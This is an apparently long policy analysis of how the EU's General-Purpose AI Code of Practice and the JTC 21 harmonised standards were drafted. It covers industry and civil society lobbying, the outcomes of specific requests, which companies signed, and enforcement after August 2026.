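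Better evidence did not necessarily change the platforms' behaviour. In June 2025, Google announced the end of the feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. According to *Report September 2025* (2025), which fact-checkers filed under the code, Google apparently did not tell the task force that oversees the code. A year later, Botan (2026) still found in *Accountability in name only* that promises of transparency towards fact-checkers were "largely unfulfilled" at Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok.

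Companies also stop reporting figures for an indicator when they withdraw from the measure behind it. If LinkedIn no longer promises to work with fact-checkers, it doesn't have to report that it isn't doing so. The code on marking AI-generated content partly avoids this problem because signatories must accept all the commitments in a section.

### How JTC 21 reaches agreement

The GPAI code is meant to last only until harmonised standards can replace it, so how European bodies write such standards matters for its future. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have national organisations as members, such as DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. These rules are separate from those for general-purpose models.

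CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) contains the common rules for standards work. In simplified form, a European standard goes through four stages:

1. **Drafting.** National bodies nominate experts, who write the text in a working group.
2. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies collect comments. Anyone from a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out.
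3. **Resolving comments.** The committee decides which changes to accept.
4. **Approval.** The national bodies vote, with more weight for larger countries. If the standard passes, every member must adopt it as a national standard.

In standards work, consensus means that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial issue after the committee has tried to reconcile the different views. A determined minority can therefore delay a text or push it towards vaguer wording, even if it would lose a vote. The GPAI chairs could choose between conflicting comments, which is partly why they finished in less than a year.

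### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the JTC 21 committee's 143 members (about 79 people) came from companies or consultancies. Kroet (2025) also reported the 55% figure in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

The figure supports the claim that industry is the largest group, but not the claim that it controls the result. National bodies cast the final votes, and a small software company may disagree with a large one. Companies also employ many of the engineers who know how to test these systems. But working groups write most of the detailed wording, and there an organisation that can pay several experts to attend every meeting has an advantage over a charity with one volunteer. A multinational can also have employees in several national delegations.

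The Observatory also objected to the strict confidentiality rules and the lack of public minutes and participant lists. *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered that transparency is a key principle of standards organisations and part of a mandatory code of conduct, which the chair reminds participants of at each meeting. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because participants can follow the code while outsiders still can't find out who asked for a particular sentence.

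The complaint later reached the European Ombudsman, whose inquiry *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* concerns the Commission's oversight of the standards bodies. The committee has tried to widen participation through a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews the trade unions' newsletter.

Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue for a larger change, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", where a standard raises serious political disagreement. This would make a public authority responsible for the political choices. But the Commission would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies, and would have to separate political questions from technical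 ones.

### A provision the committee left out

Article 10(5) of the AI Act shows how difficult that separation can be. It lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The conditions include that this is "strictly necessary" and that other data would not be enough.

JTC 21 did not write a standard for this provision. Davenport, writing as a working-group convenor, explains why in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The provision gives providers a conditional permission, not a requirement. The committee also lacked earlier work to build on, specific knowledge of the subject, and a way to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

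The Ada Lovelace Institute had expected this kind of gap, warning that lawmakers were relying on standards to clarify the Act even though standards were unlikely to settle its difficult legal and political questions. In this case, the committee was probably right to stop. Engineers could have invented a test for strict necessity, but if a court had later rejected it, providers who relied on it would have used sensitive data unlawfully.

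### Acceptable risk in the Act and in the draft standard

The committee did draft a standard, prEN 18228, covering Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. StandICT.eu summarises the draft in a standards database entry, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*.

| Step | Article 9 of the AI Act | Draft standard prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
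| Find the risks | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Hazards linked to the system, for the same three interests |
| Assess them | Estimate and evaluate them, including under foreseeable misuse | Estimate and evaluate them by a set process |
| Reduce them | Adopt suitable measures | Control the risks and monitor whether the controls work |
| Decide whether the rest is tolerable | The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | The provider sets objective criteria; the standard sets no levels |

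The hardest question, in the last row, is how much risk is acceptable. The Act does not specify this, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* confirms that the draft standard doesn't either. The draft standard requires providers to set their own criteria, which at least prevents them from judging each result by instinct.

Suppose two companies sell credit-scoring software, and both find that their systems wrongly reject reliable borrowers more often when they are women than when they are men. The first company accepts a gap of up to two percentage points, and the second accepts up to eight. If both have set objective criteria and followed the process, both could probably claim to meet this part of the standard, even though the first company's limit gives women applying for loans much better protection.

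It makes sense for the standard not to set a single acceptable level of risk, because it has to cover exam software, recruitment tools and medical products, and no one number would suit them all. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also leaves manufacturers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. But medical engineers can find specific limits in other standards, such as how much electric current may leak from a device. No comparable limits have been agreed for unequal treatment by an algorithm.

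The GPAI code leaves the same decision to providers, who define their own risk tiers. JTC 21 made the same choice under different rules and with different participants, so the chairs' fast timetable cannot be the only reason for it. Experts can more easily agree on the steps of an assessment than on how much harm the public should tolerate.

### Delays and the state of the standards in 2026

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. DIN's project record for the risk standard starts in April 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft for public enquiry, is dated May 2026, more than a year after the original deadline. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) schedules the German enquiry on the bilingual version for 11 September to 11 November. The committee still has to resolve the comments before the standard can become final.

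In December 2025, ETUC reported on a new calendar from the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen. The calendar relies on strict time limits for resolving comments, although its dates are regularly updated. Such limits would make it harder to delay a standard by prolonging the discussion. They might also lead the committee to settle difficult comments with vague wording when time runs out. ETSI avoided much of this work on its AI security specification by starting from a finished UK code.

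The quality management standard has moved faster. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as EN 18286:2026, without the "pr" that marks a draft. The standard covers how a company organises its work, including how it assigns responsibilities and keeps procedures up to date. Companies have used similar standards for decades, and a committee can agree that someone must be responsible for risk without deciding how much risk that person may accept.

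Even a finished European standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

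## Who asked for changes to the EU code and who got them

Nobody who commented on the GPAI code had a vote on it, unlike the national bodies that vote on the final text of a European standard. The chairs could adopt rules that most commenters disliked. In a sample of fifteen requests, companies got more of what they wanted than civil society groups did. Comparing only requests about the same draft removes much of this gap.

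### Measuring influence

The most common method is to list what each party asked for and check whether the final text contains it. Political scientists call this preference attainment. It shows who got what they wanted, but not who caused the change.

A request can match an outcome without having caused it, since several parties may have asked for the same thing or the drafters may have already decided on it. The chairs had described the KPIs as preliminary before Microsoft criticised the targets for research hours, so they might have removed the targets anyway. Some lobbyists also ask for more than they expect to get, which makes a good compromise look like a defeat. Comparing requests with outcomes also misses campaigns that succeed by preventing a change.

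Two studies used versions of this method on a large scale. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes that agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

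Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covers 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. Klüver used text analysis to estimate each group's position and see whether EU policy moved towards it. A group's success depended on the combined information, public support and economic power of the coalition that wanted the same result.

Drafters' explanations are stronger evidence than a match between a request and a change in the text, because they at least show which complaints the drafters had in mind. The parties' opinions of the result are weaker evidence, because lobbyists who sound satisfied have less of a case for further changes. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that CCIA still found the final text too prescriptive, while a group of MEPs complained that it had weakened risk assessment.

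### Fifteen requests and their outcomes

The industry requests come from Microsoft, Google and CCIA. Microsoft made its requests in two papers in the German Lobbyregister. Google's German subsidiary sent members of the Bundestag a one-page paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, on 17 February 2025, according to Google's entry in the same register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). CCIA published its demands in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* on Disruptive Competition Project, a blog it runs.

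CDT, CAIDP, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute are on the other side. The Future of Life Institute used its entry in the German register to ask for compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties.

The table lists each request once, even if several organisations made it, and treats a clear complaint as a request.

| Request | Author and date (2025) | Draft | Outcome in the final text |
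|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | | | |
| Drop targets for engineering hours | Microsoft, 10 February | Second | Granted |
| Make security measures less prescriptive | Microsoft, 10 February | Second | Partly: providers set their own goal, but must use the listed controls or equivalents |
| End six-monthly adequacy and adherence reports | Microsoft, 10 February | Second | Partly: a yearly assessment, which providers need not send in |
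| Drop "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Microsoft, 10 February | Second | Partly: the phrase is gone, but evaluators still get free access |
| Make outside testing before release optional | Google, 17 February; Microsoft, 8 April; CCIA, spring | Second and third | Refused |
| Drop the risk assessment due four weeks after notification | Microsoft, 8 April | Third | Granted |
| Take manipulation off the mandatory list | Microsoft, 8 April | Third | Refused |
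| Make near-miss reporting voluntary | Microsoft, 8 April | Third | Partly: narrowed to near-misses in a relevant pattern |
| **Civil society** | | | |
| Put risks to fundamental rights on the mandatory list | CDT, 18 March; CAIDP, spring | Third | Refused |
| Take account of a model's reach | CDT, 18 March | Third | Partly: reach is a contributing factor |
| Make publication the default | CDT, 18 March | Third | Refused |
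| Keep outside assessment compulsory | CDT, 18 March; Future of Life Institute, by June | Third | Partly: compulsory testing, with exemptions |
| Have outside assessors look for risks the provider missed | CDT, 18 March | Third | Refused |
| Replace "are encouraged" with "commit to" | CAIDP, early 2025 | Second and third | Partly: for example, promoting a healthy risk culture became a duty |
| Strengthen information-sharing before release | Ada Lovelace Institute, spring | Third | Refused |

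The chairs granted two of the eight industry requests in full and four in part. They granted none of the seven civil society requests in full and three in part. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Microsoft could fairly say that it lost on near-misses, because the final text kept a duty to report some of them.

In their notes to the third draft, the chairs link three of the partial successes (on security, adherence assessments and evaluators' access) to complaints like Microsoft's. The final text has no such notes, so there is no comparable evidence linking its changes to anyone's requests on the third draft.

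### Two direct conflicts

On two measures, companies and civil society groups asked for opposite things, and each side won once.

The chairs sided with Microsoft on the early risk assessment. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that most models would still be in training four weeks after notification, so an assessment at that point would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed early information-sharing and thought it would reveal more risks "if made more robust".

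Microsoft was right that an early assessment could not describe the finished model, but an official could have read the assessment's forecasts and plans as provisional. The chairs could have delayed the assessment until training ended and still given the AI Office information before launch.

The drafters sided with civil society on outside testing. Google objected to compulsory outside assessment at every step of development, although the second draft required it in only two situations. Microsoft wanted the code to encourage outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. Microsoft's amendment would have left out many of the companies that build the most capable models, because they have their own experts.

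### Limits of the count

The sample is small and unbalanced. Microsoft made all eight industry requests, alone or with others, and CDT made five of the seven on the other side. The AI Office received hundreds of submissions in each round and did not publish all of them. Google sent the German economics ministry a 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft closed, so its one-page summary covers only a small part of its case.

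Timing also favoured the companies, because four of Microsoft's requests concerned only the second draft, which gave the chairs two chances to act on them. Of the requests about the third draft, the chairs granted two of the companies' four, one in full and one in part. They granted three of the civil society groups' seven, all in part. This difference is too small to show a bias.

The count also gives every request equal weight, and it leaves out one of the most important. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Google and Microsoft both sent EU member states confidential papers asking for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The chairs removed this risk from the mandatory list in the third draft. Adding this request would give the companies three full successes out of nine.

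The two papers used identical wording on this point. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had coordinated their positions, and they must at least have shared a source, such as a trade association. The identical wording doesn't show that the companies persuaded the chairs, who gave legal reasons for the change.

### Who could talk to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl based their April 2025 investigation on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. They found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but only model providers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up almost half of the reported list of invitees.

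The other 350 or so organisations took part mainly in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could speak only if they had a slot. They could not write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Sources said the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but had not done so.

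Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. Most of the civil society requests in the table date from this late stage.

The investigators also questioned the choice of consultants. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies helped the AI Office run the process and, according to sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google, and the Centre's paying members included large technology companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The investigators did not show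 that the consultants had distorted any comment.

Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral, and several of its sources were anonymous. But named participants described the restrictions in detail, and no one disputes that the provider workshops took place.

### The case for privileged access

Article 56 of the AI Act offers some support for the workshops. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also know their models best and are the only ones who have to comply. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a possible compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

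Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but one company in a workshop with the chairs can probably make its case better than a hundred organisations voting on questions.

The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the investigators' request for comment before publication. When the final text appeared, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen presented the companies' involvement as an advantage: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The chairs explained many changes in their notes to the drafts, but they signed a confidentiality declaration that requires the AI Office's approval to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030.

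Providers' better access did not always lead to weaker rules. They had workshops throughout the process, yet in the third draft the chairs made outside assessment harder to avoid.

### The unpublished final draft

Access may have mattered most between March and July 2025, when the public had no new text to comment on. People in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft.

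After publication, a group of MEPs that included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss made a more specific complaint. They wrote that the Commission had allowed late changes to public transparency and risk assessment without consulting Parliament, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

If the report was accurate, providers could object to exact sentences while everyone else had to guess what the draft contained. The Commission had a reason to show providers the draft, since it needed to know whether they would sign the code. But outsiders can't tell what providers changed at this stage, if anything, without a copy of that draft.

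Benifei was more favourable in a separate statement. He said negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

### Pressure from the US government

US officials supported the companies' case. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that AI regulation could kill the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined US technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code (Euronews, 2025). According to Bloomberg, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the mission called the code too burdensome and urged the EU to pause the AI Act.

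The chairs had removed the KPIs and taken discrimination off the mandatory list by March, so the letter cannot have caused either change. The February threats and the companies' own complaints both came early enough that they could have influenced the chairs, but nothing in the chairs' notes distinguishes the effect of one from the other.

After the letter, the chairs weakened some duties but strengthened others. They dropped the early risk assessment, widened the search for additional risks, and required updates every six months on the most capable models. If the US government was trying to weaken the code as a whole, it had limited success. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that in August the US government was still accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

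### Four explanations compared

Influence is only one possible explanation for a change. The chairs may also have stayed within the limits of the AI Act, avoided measures based on immature science, or written down what companies already did. The table shows which of these explanations would have predicted each of six decisions by the chairs.

| Decision | Limits of the Act | Immature science | Existing company practice | Threat not to sign |
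|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop targets for hours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the early risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep outside testing compulsory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keep manipulation on the mandatory list | No | No | No | No |
| Take discrimination off the mandatory list | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limit publication to necessary summaries | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The Act best explains the change on publication, because Article 55 doesn't require providers to publish their reports. Bitkom also considered the final text closer to the law than the early drafts. But Article 56 expressly allows KPIs, so the Act did not require the chairs to remove the targets for hours.

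The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to demand firm conclusions about an unfinished model, but it does little to explain the decision on outside testing, because the chairs kept that duty even though the field was young.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the third draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised, which made it more useful for compliance than for raising standards. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the code might merely legitimise existing practices. That criticism fits outside testing, since the White House commitments of 2023 already included red-teaming by independent experts. But the chairs departed from those commitments by adding manipulation and leaving out bias.

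None of the four explanations accounts for why the chairs kept manipulation in the code. Microsoft argued that manipulation was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and that another part of the AI Act already dealt with it. The chairs had given much the same arguments for removing discrimination. They probably considered manipulation by advanced models a more serious danger, so their own judgement should count as a fifth explanation.

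The threat not to sign fits four of the six decisions, more than any other explanation does. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any concession to companies would fit. The two decisions that don't fit are more informative. The chairs refused Google's and Microsoft's requests on outside testing and also decided against Microsoft on manipulation, yet both companies signed.

### Who signed and who refused

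Companies openly threatened not to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign the second draft without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. CCIA explained that if the code demanded more than the AI Act, signing would leave a company worse off than staying out.

A company's refusal to sign would have mattered because the safety chapter applies to so few companies. The drafters expected it to be relevant to 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give providers everything, but "enough to get them to sign".

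On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 initial signatories. Kroet (2025) names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among them. Google signed with strong reservations about Europe's competitiveness but acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting the EU's economic goals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

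Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it would restrict innovation. It later signed the EU's code on AI-generated content, so it doesn't reject codes of practice on principle.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that the safety measures were not the hardest part for every company to accept. A nonprofit representative made a similar point about lobbying, saying the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation but that "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

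The list has since changed. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a regularly updated web page, named 28 companies besides xAI. By September, it named 21 besides xAI. Eight companies were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had been added. Meta was still absent. The Commission gave no reason for the changes on the page. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so their departure hardly affects the safety chapter.

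The signatures support a limited version of the threat explanation. Most leading Western developers signed even though the chairs had not met every demand, and Meta did not sign despite large concessions. It is impossible to know whether Google or OpenAI would have signed a stricter text.

### The position since August 2026

Refusing to sign the code is riskier now than it was while companies were negotiating the text. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi.

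The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which gives employees an official channel even though the chairs dropped the reference to one from the final text.

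The Commission can still question companies that have signed the code. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The same month, three civil society organisations, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully and, where necessary, move from information requests to evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU itself to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.
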